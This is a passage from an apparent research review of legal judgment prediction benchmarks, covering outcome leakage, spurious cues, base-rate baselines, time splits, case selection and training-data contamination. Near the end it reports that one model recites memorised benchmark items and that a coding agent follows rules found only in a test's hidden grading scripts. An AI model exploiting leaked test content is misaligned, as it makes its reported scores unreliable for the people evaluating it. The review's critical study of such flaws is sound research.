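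The gains in agreement are uncertain because they come from only 25 test cases for the first task and 50 for the second. In the first task, the expert who rejected the words also marked the paragraphs, which could inflate the agreement. The second task avoids this problem because its marked passages came from an earlier study, and its gain was about as large.

Which words are spurious is also debatable. The expert rejected "detained" and "arrested" for the second task, although the Convention has an article on unlawful detention, and "religious" for a related task, because religion can come up under many articles and does not by itself show whether the state violated any of them. Another expert might have kept all three.

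### When a program only recognizes the topic

These words are hard to classify because they help answer one question but not another. "Detained" is a good clue that a case concerns Article 5, the right to liberty, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether the state violated that right.

LexGLUE, a set of tests of legal language understanding, includes one task in which a program must identify the articles the applicant alleged were violated and another in which it must identify the articles the court found violated. The first is close to sorting texts by topic, since a story about a fined journalist probably involves freedom of expression and one about seized land probably involves property. The second is supposed to require a judgment on the merits, but a program can do well on it by recognizing the topic, because most allegations in the dataset succeeded. In the training cases, the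 court found a violation in about 79% of allegations across the ten articles. The rate was 85% for fair trials and 87% for property, but only 31% for discrimination.

Santosh and colleagues separated the two abilities by giving the network the list of alleged articles along with the facts, so it only had to decide which allegations the court upheld. The original network's macro-F1 rose from 0.588 to 0.682. They also used a stricter score, which counts an article as a negative example only if the applicant alleged it and the court rejected the allegation. On that score the network improved much less, from 0.553 to 0.590, and the best version reached 0.612. A rule that finds a violation whenever the applicant alleges one would score roughly 0.8 if the court upheld the same share of allegations in the test cases as in the training cases. The test cases are more recent and that share may differ,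 but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on whether the networks had learned much about what makes an allegation succeed.

Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022), in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, measured the same weakness by testing programs on rejected claims. In the usual setup, an article is labeled 0 both when the court rejected a claim under it and when nobody raised it, so a program gets credit for predicting that a case about a land seizure does not involve torture. Programs of one standard design reached an F1 of 0.75 on violations but only 0.10 on rejected claims, slightly below the 0.11 of random guessing. A shortage of examples does not seem to explain this. For Article 13, the right to an effective remedy in one's own country, the training set had more rejected claims (1,197) than violations (1,031), yet the standard programs did not identify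 a single rejection correctly.

Their own model first estimates whether a lawyer would make a claim and then whether the court would uphold it:

P(claim rejected) = P(claim made) × (1 − P(violation, if claimed))

This raised the F1 on rejected claims to 0.24. For example, the model was right and the best standard programs were wrong about a complaint by religious parents in Germany whose children the state had placed in foster care because the parents caned them. The court found no violation of their right to family life. Valvoda and colleagues think their model does better because claims are easy to predict and it uses the fact that a violation requires a claim. They do not believe that it learned any law.

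The two teams disagree about whether a program should be given the claims. Santosh and colleagues consider this realistic because the court knows the allegations when it decides. Valvoda and colleagues object that claims do not exist until a lawyer has worked on the case, and that only the facts are available earlier. They are right about the claims when the user has not yet seen a lawyer. But the facts sections in these datasets come from the court's own judgments, written long after the lawyer made the claims, so the same objection applies to the facts too.

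Predicting allegations is a legitimate task in itself, and *Universal Legal Article Prediction* (2025) still uses the Strasbourg data for it. A high score shows that a program can identify which rights a story involves. This could help someone draft a complaint but not estimate its chances of success.

### Punctuation and function words

A cue can be unrelated to a court's procedure. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, used causal inference, the study of which correlations reflect causes, to explain how a program could come to depend on punctuation. They treat a court text as a mixture of information that legally decides the case and information that does not, such as grammar, the writer's habits or the defendant's age. Only the deciding information should cause the judgment, but the two kinds occur together in the training texts, so a program can fit the judgments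 by using either. An ordinary test does not show which kind the program used, because the test cases come from the same court as the training cases and the accidental correlations hold in both.

Chen and colleagues then masked words one at a time and recorded how much this changed the predictions of Legal-BERT, a language model trained on legal documents. Punctuation marks and function words such as "the" dominated the 5% of words with the most influence. In one case, masking one opening square bracket changed the prediction from no violation to violations of five articles.

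The evidence that models generally depend on such marks is weaker than this example suggests. Commas and "the" are the most common items in almost any English text, so they would dominate a list of influential words even if influence were spread at random. The paper's figures also conflict. According to its text, irrelevant edits change at least 14.40% of Legal-BERT's judgments, but its table of results gives less than 0.5% for every type of edit on the Strasbourg tasks. Two other models did change 17% to 18% of their predictions on one task when the researchers masked single words of any kind. The square bracket shows that such failures can happen, but according to the table they are rare in Legal-BERT.

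As a remedy, Chen and colleagues used software to extract who did what to whom from each text and steered the model's attention towards those words. Macro-F1 for predicting the violated articles rose from 0.660 to 0.685. Their example of the improvement is a case where the new model relied on the word "detention", which they regard as causally relevant, but the expert who worked with Santosh and colleagues had rejected "detained" as a cue for the same task.

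A later study outside law, *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), suggests that larger models have a related problem. It found that language models rely on accidental links between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area, but it did not test models that reason step by step before answering.

### Tests with part of the question hidden

The simplest way to look for accidental cues is to withhold information that a system should need and see whether it still answers correctly. Researchers call this a partial-input baseline. It became well known in 2018 through work on natural language inference, in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. Nobody should be able to classify the second sentence without reading the first.

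Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple program only the second sentence of each pair. It was right on 67% of a leading dataset, where always choosing the most common answer gave 34%. The cues came from the people paid to write the sentences, who often just added a negation when asked for a false statement, as in "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same on ten datasets and did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer on six. On one of them, their program outscored the best published system that used both sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same kind of cues when language models wrote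 the sentences instead.

Researchers can try to remove accidental cues by discarding the items that a program can answer from partial input, but Gururangan and colleagues warned that this can create new cues. If researchers delete every false statement containing "no", the word remains in the other two classes and becomes a cue for them instead.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, August 2026) shows another limit of this repair in a legal test. Ovcharov took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's official exam for appeal judges and showed language models only the four options, without the question. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, got 38%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. It answered 1,419 questions correctly under all eight random orderings of the options, where chance would produce less than one. Ovcharov then removed the questions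 that Haiku could often answer this way. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku fell to 20%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 still got 52% from the options alone.

Part of such a score can come from habitually choosing one letter. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered "A" to 92% of the remaining questions and scored 29%, because "A" is correct more often than the other letters. Ovcharov corrected for this by placing the right answer in each position in turn. Of eighteen models other than Haiku, four still scored clearly above chance, including GPT-5.6 by 26.5 percentage points and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 24. LEXam, a set of law school exam questions, did not have this problem because its options have the form "i and iii" and mean nothing without the question.

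GPT-5.6 may be using legal knowledge when it answers the Ukrainian exam with the questions hidden. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". A person who knows the civil code would recognize "minor" as the statutory wording. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes picking the odd one out from inferring the hidden question, and treats only the first as a serious flaw. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of 12 models and found that they also recalled facts and eliminated options. The Ukrainian exam may therefore measure knowledge of what statutes provide, but a candidate can answer many of its questions correctly without applying that knowledge.

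Researchers can also change something that should affect the answer and see whether the answer changes. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) kept the facts of each case but replaced the statute or precedent with an unrelated one. When told to justify a verdict, seven openly available language models named the correct authority in at least two thirds of their answers. Yet replacing the authority changed the verdict in 30% to 77% of trials on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, and in at most 22% on a test about the holdings of American cases. An unchanged verdict isn't always a failure, since a model that has learned the right law might correctly ignore a wrong citation. Still, the results give little reason to assume that a verdict depends on the authority cited for it.

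### Cues that affect real decisions

The word "represented" is a poor guide outside the dataset, since adding it to an application would not change the ruling. Other cues have no legal weight but influence courts. Suppose one tribunal judge tends to believe employers' witnesses more readily than other judges do. Moving the warehouse worker's overtime claim to that judge would lower its chance of success, so a lawyer advising the worker should take the judge into account. But the judge could not cite that tendency as a reason for dismissing the claim.

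In Strasbourg cases, the name of the accused state is only partly an accidental cue. A government's identity is no legal ground for finding a violation, but some states have recurring problems, such as overcrowded prisons, so the name can stand in for facts that a short text omits. When Santosh and colleagues suppressed it, macro-F1 for the violated articles fell from 0.584 to 0.564, the largest loss from suppressing any single cue. Someone testing legal reasoning would want to remove the state's name, though a forecaster might keep it.

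In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed details that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or whether the trial was broadcast. They tested 65 such factors, leaving out crimes for which a factor is legally relevant, as occupation is in bribery cases. On average, changing a detail altered the sentence a model gave in over 15% of cases. Some of this is noise, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, but 14 of 15 models also showed systematic bias. Where sex or household registration made a difference, models were generally more lenient to women and harsher to people registered in rural areas. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in Chinese courts.

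The models whose sentences were closer to the real ones also tended to be more biased. Hu and colleagues infer that learning the patterns of real courts makes models more accurate but less fair. That is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across a small number of models, none of which was accurate. Their sentences were off by more than five years on average. Models also don't simply copy people's biases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that high social status and similar advantages swayed language models less than they sway people, but that the models were more inclined than people to see victims as virtuous.

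If a benchmark uses the sentences courts actually imposed as its labels, a model that ignores a defendant's rural registration loses points wherever the registration influenced the court. That is appropriate for a test of forecasting, but a test of legal reasoning has to compare versions of a case that differ only in the irrelevant detail. It has to count any change in the model's sentence as an error, even if the change brings the model closer to the court's decision.

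## Base rates, time order and the selection of cases

A program's accuracy can mislead even if it reads texts free of leaks and ignores every accidental cue. Accuracy also depends on how often the court gives the same answer, when the court decided the test cases, and which disputes ended in a judgment.

### What a constant guess already achieves

Take a court that reverses 70% of the lower-court rulings it reviews. Always answering "reverse" gives a baseline of 70%, so a model with 72% accuracy has gained two of the thirty points that were still available. The baseline-adjusted score expresses this as a fraction:

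adjusted score = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Here the adjusted score is (0.72 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.067, which means the model closed 6.7% of the gap between the constant guess and a perfect score. A model that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.1 got about 40% of outcomes right on questions about statutes amended after its training, where a coin toss would get 50%. Its adjusted score is about −0.2.

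How good a model's accuracy looks depends heavily on the baseline. In *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) used a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, to predict whether the US Supreme Court would reverse in about 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015. The model was right in 70.2% of cases.

Katz and colleagues dismissed the coin toss as a comparison, since few legal experts would rely on one. They considered three other rules. Common wisdom said to always guess "reverse", because the Court had reversed in 63% of cases over the previous 35 terms. But for most of its history the Court affirmed more often than it reversed. A second rule guesses the most frequent outcome in all earlier terms, which means it would still be guessing "affirm" today. The third looks back only ten terms. The table uses the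 paper's case counts to work out the constant guesses:

| Rule | Accuracy, 1816–2015 | Share of the remaining gap that the model closed |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 40.4% | 50% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 40% |
| Always "affirm" | 59.6% | 26% |
| Most frequent outcome of the last ten terms | 67.5% | 8% |

The 8% figure slightly understates the model's performance, because Katz and colleagues chose the ten-term window with hindsight, which helped the baseline. The model did better on the votes of individual justices, closing about 17% of the gap. But its performance against both the ten-term rule and "always reverse" declined under Chief Justice Roberts, who took office in 2005, and that is the period a present-day user would care about.

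A lower accuracy can reflect more skill if always guessing the most common outcome would also score lower. *ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models could predict the outcomes of American class actions, lawsuits that one person brings on behalf of many, using the complaints from about 10,800 cases. With the full text, the best model reached 63.3% accuracy. Plaintiffs lost 50.8% of the cases, so always predicting a loss would have scored 50.8%, and the model closed about a quarter of the gap between that score and 100%. Human experts, at 53%, closed less than a twentieth.

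The adjusted score can also understate how useful a program is. *From Judging Lawyers to Predicting Outcomes*, by the legal software company Judicata, reported 72% accuracy on California appeals, with 79% of affirmances and 56% of reversals predicted correctly. These figures imply that the courts affirmed in about 70% of the cases, so always guessing "affirm" would have been nearly as accurate. But that rule never finds a reversal, whereas Judicata's program was right roughly half the time when it predicted one, compared with a reversal rate of about 30%. Such predictions are useful to a lawyer deciding whether to appeal, and macro-F1 would reflect this.

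### Testing on later cases

Researchers often shuffle cases from all years before dividing them into training and test sets. With this random split, a program can learn from a 2019 judgment and then "predict" one from 2012. With a chronological split, the program trains on earlier cases and is tested on later ones, just as anyone forecasting a pending case has only past cases to learn from.

Time order matters because legislatures amend statutes, courts reinterpret them, and judges retire. Katz and colleagues note that the Supreme Court's caseload fell from about 150 cases a term between 1950 and 1990 to fewer than 90 afterwards. Spelling also changes. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020), a program that wrote newspaper headlines did better when trained on recent years, partly because newspapers had begun to write "US" instead of "U.S."

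*EUROPA* (2024) compared random and chronological splits on judgments of the European Union's top court. The task was to produce the key phrases that describe a judgment, not to predict its outcome. The same model scored 14.1 points higher on phrases that appear in the text when the split was random.

For outcomes, Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, used 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from before the war, from the years after Russia annexed Crimea, and from the full-scale invasion. Ovcharov trained a language model on each period and tested it on all three. These are the macro-F1 scores of one model, on a scale from 0 to 100:

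| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

The pre-war model lost 20.3 points on wartime cases, and the other three models in the study lost between 11 and 27. Outdated training explains only part of this. A model trained on wartime decisions also found wartime cases hard, scoring 60.3, so about 7 of the 20 points reflect harder cases and about 13 reflect old training data. (The paper gives slightly different scores for the same models elsewhere, so these figures could be off by about three points.)

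This model lost accuracy in only one direction, as the wartime version did slightly better on pre-war cases than the pre-war version did. Ovcharov's explanation is that new law mostly adds to old law, so a model can still learn earlier rules from later decisions, while pre-war decisions contain nothing about martial law. That may be right, but the inputs were the facts sections of finished judgments, so the loss may instead have occurred because courts changed the stock phrases that reveal outcomes.

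Ovcharov's claim that the leading legal benchmarks split their cases at random is too sweeping, since *EUROPA* had already described chronological splits as the usual practice in legal language research. *ChronosLex* (2024) also tests period by period, because an unusual event may fall entirely on one side of a single split by date. The anomalous Strasbourg scores of 2020 show how much results can depend on the year chosen for the test. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) is a benchmark on the damages that the Strasbourg court awards for harm such as distress. From its 2,897 most recent judgments, it selects 1,000 that resemble the earlier ones in structure, which helps to separate the effect of time from a change in the mix of cases.

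Later information can also enter through the inputs. For example, a judge's overall win rate for plaintiffs may include the case being predicted. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) avoids this by calculating such rates only from cases that ended before the new one began. The Supreme Court model is less strict. One of its inputs is the time between oral argument and decision, which is informative because the fastest decisions are nearly always unanimous. Katz and colleagues reply that a user could update this number as the days pass. That works for a forecast made just before the decision but not for one made months earlier. The strictest test is to publish forecasts before the cases are decided, as Medvedeva and colleagues do on their website.

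Newer training data does not always help, because courts often have to apply the law that was in force when the events took place, even if the legislature has since changed it. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested nine language-model configurations on cases governed by the new law and cases governed by the old law. All nine scored above 0.70 on the new-law cases and below 0.25 on the old-law cases. Models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families also did worse on the old-law cases. A test made up only of recent disputes would not have shown this difference.

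### Disputes that never reach a judgment

Most disputes end without a judgment, and those that do reach one are unusual. Suppose the warehouse worker's overtime claim is worth £4,000 and a hearing would cost each side £1,000. If both sides think the worker has a 90% chance of winning, the worker expects to gain £2,600 from a hearing and the employer expects to lose £4,600. Any payment between those amounts suits them both, so they should settle. But if the worker estimates the chance at 80% and the employer at 20%, the worker will not accept less than £2,200 and the employer will not pay more than £1,800. More generally, and leaving aside pride and bluffing, the parties go to a hearing when

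(worker's estimate − employer's estimate) × amount at stake > total cost of the hearing

Clear cases therefore tend to drop out, leaving the tribunal with those in which informed people read the evidence differently. Judgments are thus a harder test than ordinary disputes would be, and a program with a mediocre score on them may still do well on simple claims. It could also do badly on simple claims if it was trained only on contested cases, because it would have seen few simple ones.

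Win rates in decided cases do not apply to all claims either. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 workers with overtime claims, 900 have strong evidence and settle for most of what they are owed. The other 100 go to a hearing, and 40 win. A program trained on the judgments would learn that such claims succeed 40% of the time, although 94% of the workers got money.

Courts may decide only a small share of lawsuits, as the class actions show. Semo and colleagues counted every settlement as a win for the plaintiff, whether the defendant paid millions or a token sum. Settlements made up 48.6% of their cases, and another 42.2% ended in dismissals that nobody opposed, which counted as losses. The court dismissed only 7.0% at the defendant's request. So about nine in ten labels reflect what the parties did. Predicting these labels is useful to a lawyer who wants to know whether a case will produce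 a settlement, but it is poor evidence that a model can predict judgments, let alone apply the law.

Appealed cases are also a selected group. Medvedeva and McBride point out that many losing parties who could appeal do not, and that many courts publish only some of their decisions. The US Supreme Court also chooses its own cases, and Zambrano (2025) notes in *The Judge Variable* that it accepts those with a plausible basis for reversal. That helps explain why predicting "always reverse" works there while predicting "always affirm" works in California's appeal courts. Reversal rates in these courts are therefore a poor guide to how often lower courts make mistakes.

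Litigants may also pick cases for their effect on the law, in which case the resulting precedents are not a random sample. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (2025) models a campaigner who brings cases to a higher court to shape the rule that lower courts learn from its decisions. It also examines whether the campaigner should ever bring a case they are certain to lose.

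Discarding doubtful items can make a test easier. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) started with 300 court documents, ten of them labelled "partially granted". All ten labels were disputed in an independent check, and that outcome was dropped from the test. Of the 273 documents left, 84.2% were "granted" and only 15 were "denied", so a model could miss every denial and still score above 94%.

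### Thirteen French judges

Zambrano asked how much it matters which judge hears a case. The data were 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where a child should live after the parents separate, an area where the law gives judges wide discretion. The rulings came from 10,306 cases, with a separate ruling for each child. The courts placed the child with the mother in 67.3% of rulings, with the father in 22.3%, and in shared residence in 10.5%.

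A language model extracted facts from each judgment, such as each parent's requests, the child's wishes and any history of abuse. Zambrano then trained a "specialist" program for each of the 13 presiding judges with more than 300 rulings, and one "generalist" on the 11,975 rulings by the other judges. French law makes it a crime to use judges' names to profile them, so Zambrano replaced the names with code words.

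The study's headline comparison is a macro-F1 of 92.85 for the best specialist against 82.63 for the generalist. But the specialist's score comes from 63 rulings by one judge, and the generalist's from 2,376 rulings by many others. The fair comparison gives both programs the same judge's cases, and Zambrano reports that too, for three learning methods:

| Method | Judges for whom the specialist did better | Specialist's average lead, in macro-F1 points |
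|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 of 13 | 5.3 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 9 of 13 | 2.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9 of 13 | 5.8 |

In this comparison, the generalist support vector machine beat the specialist by 88.59 to 86.54 on the cases of the judge behind the headline figure. But the specialists did better in 31 of 39 comparisons with far less training data, which suggests that they had learned patterns specific to individual judges.

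The specialist's advantage over the generalist may not have come from learning the judge's habits. Each judge sat mostly in one city, so a specialist also learned that court's caseload and customs. A bigger worry is that Zambrano set aside a fifth of each judge's rulings for testing but does not mention keeping children from the same family together. If one child's ruling was in the training set and a brother's was in the test set, the specialist's training data practically contained the answer, while the generalist's did not. The study also does not describe splitting the rulings by date, so it does not show that a judge's earlier rulings predict later ones. Some of the extracted facts, such as whether a father is a fit parent, may already be the judge's own conclusions.

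If judges differ, a program that does not know who will hear a case cannot reach 100%. Suppose two equally busy judges would decide a fifth of cases differently, and chance determines who gets which case. On average, the program can get at most half of that fifth right, so its ceiling is 90%. If the baseline is 70%, a program that scores 80% is a third of the way from the baseline to 100%, but halfway to the ceiling. Nobody knows the real ceiling, because courts do not give the same case to two judges independently, and Zambrano found it impractical to recruit judges for an experiment.

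In a test of legal reasoning, the labels in divided cases depend on which judges were sitting, so a forecaster who knew the judge's name could score higher. A very high score from a program that lacks the name is therefore suspicious. Scores of about 99% on decisions of the French Court of Cassation would leave almost no room for judges to differ. Zambrano has a simpler explanation, which is that the court's wording reveals the outcome. The court typically introduces an appellant's argument with "alors, selon le moyen, que" when it is going to reject the appeal, and with "alors que" when it is going to allow it.

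## Models that have seen the test

Watson and colleagues could keep their training and test cases apart because they chose both. Nobody outside the company can do this for a commercial language model, because the developer seldom discloses its training text. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the ten highest-ranked models on a public leaderboard had a disclosed training set.

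That text probably includes a lot of legal material. Courts publish their judgments, lawyers comment on them, later courts quote them, and researchers post benchmarks built from them with the answers attached. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy a new benchmark into other repositories, forums and datasets, which makes it hard for a developer to exclude. The makers of *ChJGBench* (2026), a test of writing Chinese court judgments, admit that they cannot tell whether the models they tested had trained on its cases. (Moral vignettes have the same problem, since the best-known dilemmas are in countless textbooks.)

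Some models reveal that they have seen a test by reciting it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out other questions from the same tests. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of a set of programming problems with their official solutions, in one case including a typo, and 85% of a set of science questions with their answers. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last. That correction is harsh, since the model could surely have solved some of those items anyway. None of the 20 was a legal benchmark, and most models do not recite a test so openly.

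### Picking the original out of paraphrases

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, looked for subtler signs that models had seen the test in SARA, a 2020 set of short tax cases with excerpts from US tax law. In 276 of its items, the model reads the law, the facts and a claim, such as that Alice's exemption amount is $0, and decides whether the claim follows from the law and facts or contradicts them. In another 100, it calculates how much tax somebody owes.

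*Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) introduces a quiz to check whether a model has already seen a test. Each question shows the model an original test item and three paraphrases that differ only in a few words. The model must pick the one that comes from the dataset or choose a fifth option, "none". A model that has never seen the item should have no reason to prefer the original wording.

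As with the Ukrainian exam, a model's habit of choosing certain letters can distort the score. To measure this habit, Golchin and Surdeanu first give the model a version with four paraphrases and no original. In one run, GPT-4 chose option A 29 times out of 100 and "none" 71 times, and never chose B, C or D. If the originals had then been placed at A, GPT-4 could have picked 29 of them from habit alone, so the researchers put originals only in positions that the model rarely picks. GPT-4 chose the original 88 times when it was at B, 80 times at C and 75 times at D.

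The last step subtracts whatever position bias is left:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the model picks a position when it holds the original, and p_e is how often the model picks the same position when every option is a paraphrase. If a model picks option B for 80% of items when B is the original and for 10% when every option is a paraphrase, κ is (0.80 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.78. This is the formula for the baseline-adjusted score, with p_e as the baseline.

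The estimates for SARA ranged from about 25–29% for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to 90–92% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models mostly had higher estimates than older ones from the same company.

There is good evidence that the quiz works on older models. Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two recent datasets. The quiz gave estimates of 66% to 87% when all its items came from those 1,000, and at most 5% when none did. Many alternatives do worse. Fu and colleagues found that methods based on the probability a model assigns to a text could do about as badly as random guessing on text from the models' original training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers, can conceal earlier contamination.

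The quiz is less convincing for models that reason before answering, because they can work out which option is the original without having seen it before. Each SARA paraphrase typically replaces two to four words, and the instructions asked for different words each time, so two paraphrases will usually differ more from each other than either does from the original. A model that compares the options can then pick the one closest to the rest. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had to answer immediately with a single letter. Kordjamshidi and colleagues do not report giving the quiz with newly written tax cases, which would show how many points a capable model can get by comparing options. Without that test, an estimate of 90% could reflect memory, skill at the quiz, or both.

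### Changing the tax rules

Besides using the quiz, Kordjamshidi and colleagues built new versions of the items, called SARA+, in which a remembered answer would often be wrong. One version changed amounts in the statute, another changed the figures in the cases by up to 30%, and a third changed both. They recalculated the answers by running SARA's hand-coded version of the statute in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules.

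The table gives the percentage of correct answers on claims that involve numbers, a group of 100 cases in the original:

| Model | Contamination estimate | Original | Case changed | Rule changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.5–29% | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8–37% | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9–57% | 97 | 85 | 84 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7–61% | 98 | 84 | 85 | 82 |
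| Claude Opus 4 | 60.2–63% | 95 | 83 | 84 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.1–73% | 96 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8–82% | 95 | 86 | 84 | 71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5–92% | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |

Nine strong models, including three not in the table, scored 95% to 99% on the original items but 83% to 86% when either the case or the rule changed. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 stayed near 80%.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues also tested a setup in which the language model only translated each case into Prolog facts, and a Prolog program applied the statute. With this setup, none of the nine strong models lost more than four points on any of the changed versions. (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 lost 12 and 10 points when both changed, but their scores of 80% and 84% are the same as when they answered directly, so they may be a copying error.) The researchers conclude that contamination substantially inflated the models' scores,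 and that language models are more reliable as translators than as reasoners.

### Was it memory?

If memory explains the drop, models that had memorized more should have lost more, but the results don't clearly show this. When only the rule changed, GPT-5.1 lost 13 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost 15, although their contamination estimates were roughly 50% and 90%. When both the rule and the case changed, Claude Opus 4 scored 85% and GPT-5.1 scored 73%, though Opus had the higher estimate. After a single change, the strong models all scored within a few points of 85%. Since these models come from three companies, the shared ceiling might come from the test items rather than the models.

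The way the researchers made the items gives some reason to suspect this. In the versions with changed cases, false claims are only 1% to 5% away from the correct amount, so a small arithmetic error can make a false claim look true. The original items probably left more room for error, at least in places. For example, the false claim about Alice's exemption puts it at $0, which is wrong by the whole amount. Kordjamshidi and colleagues also do not report what share of the new claims are true, so readers cannot work out what a model would score by accepting every claim. GPT-4o got the exact tax in only about 10% of the original tax calculations, yet it judged 80% of the numerical claims correctly in every version. Some of those claims may need simpler sums, but the contrast suggests that a model can score around 80% without calculating much.

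The Prolog results do not settle the matter either. A Prolog program does not make arithmetic mistakes, so translation would protect a model from errors on harder sums as well as errors caused by misleading memories. The answer key also came from the same hand-coded rules that the translated cases ran on. If a changed rule differed in meaning between the text and the code, a model that read the text correctly would be marked wrong, while the Prolog method would be marked correct. The researchers checked the new rules by hand, but only some of the new cases.

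The tax calculations are a cleaner test, because the model has to state an amount and there are no near-miss answers to reject. Average accuracy over all twelve models fell from about 58% on the original cases to 50% when both rules and cases changed. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 81% to 73% and GPT-4.1 from 42% to 32%, so Gemini 3 Pro again did not lose more, despite its higher contamination estimate. Changing the figures may also have made the arithmetic harder by replacing round salaries with awkward ones.

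The wrong answers could help show whether a model relied on memory. If it gives the amount that was due under the old rule, memory is the likely cause, while an amount that matches neither rule suggests a miscalculation. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes the first kind of error in a coding agent, Kimi K3.1, which stated rules that appeared only in a test's hidden grading scripts. When someone edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the agent kept following the old rule. Kordjamshidi and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers were of each kind. Their results are good evidence that 95–99% overstates how well these models apply tax rules to new figures, but they don't show how much of the overstatement came from memory.

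### Exposure is not the same as benefit

Even if a model trained on a test item, its score may not have benefited. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) cite evidence in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* that a model can memorize an item without using it. Fu and colleagues add that a model usually has to train on a text repeatedly before it can reproduce it word for word.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, directly measured how much seeing the answers improves a model's score. The test had 2,048 programming tasks, each with a value to fill in from four possibilities. The correct value was arbitrary, so a model could only guess it unless it had been trained on the answer. Singh trained two versions each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, giving each version the answers to a different half of the tasks. Each task could then be scored with and without exposure, so its difficulty did not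 affect the comparison.

Without exposure, the models got about 25% right, as expected from guessing among four options. Exposure raised their scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and the best score was still under 36%, even though each answer had appeared in training dozens of times. The gains depended on how Singh set up the training and differed a lot between the two models, so subtracting them from a law benchmark score would not reliably correct for exposure.

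The gain hardly shrank when Singh reworded the tasks, which suggests that paraphrasing a benchmark may not be enough to clean it. This also affects another result from the tax study, in which Kordjamshidi and colleagues paraphrased the cases that involved no calculation and found that scores barely moved. They took this as a sign that the models handle new wording well. That may be true, but the paraphrasing left the correct answers unchanged, so a model that had memorized them would have done just as well.

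### Knowing a case without depending on it

CaseHOLD, a benchmark built from American court opinions, offers a way to test whether a model needs the text it is given or already knows the answer. Judges often cite an earlier case and add a short note of its holding, the legal point the case decided. Each item is a passage with that note removed, and the model has to choose the right holding from five. Because the opinions are public, a model might recognize the cited case and ignore the passage.

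Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, had a language model replace all case names and citations with invented ones. GPT-4o's macro-F1 slipped only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. Arvin called this reassuring but not conclusive. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, repeated the test in October 2026 with newer models and added the reverse condition, in which the model sees the citation and the five options but no passage. The table shows accuracy on 406 items for five of the ten models:

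| Model | Full passage | Names and citations replaced | Citation of the case removed | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 74.4% |
| pplx-decider | 90.1% | 89.4% | 87.7% | 71.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.6% | 76.6% | 77.6% | 53.0% |
| Mistral Small | 73.4% | 67.7% | 71.9% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 34.7% |

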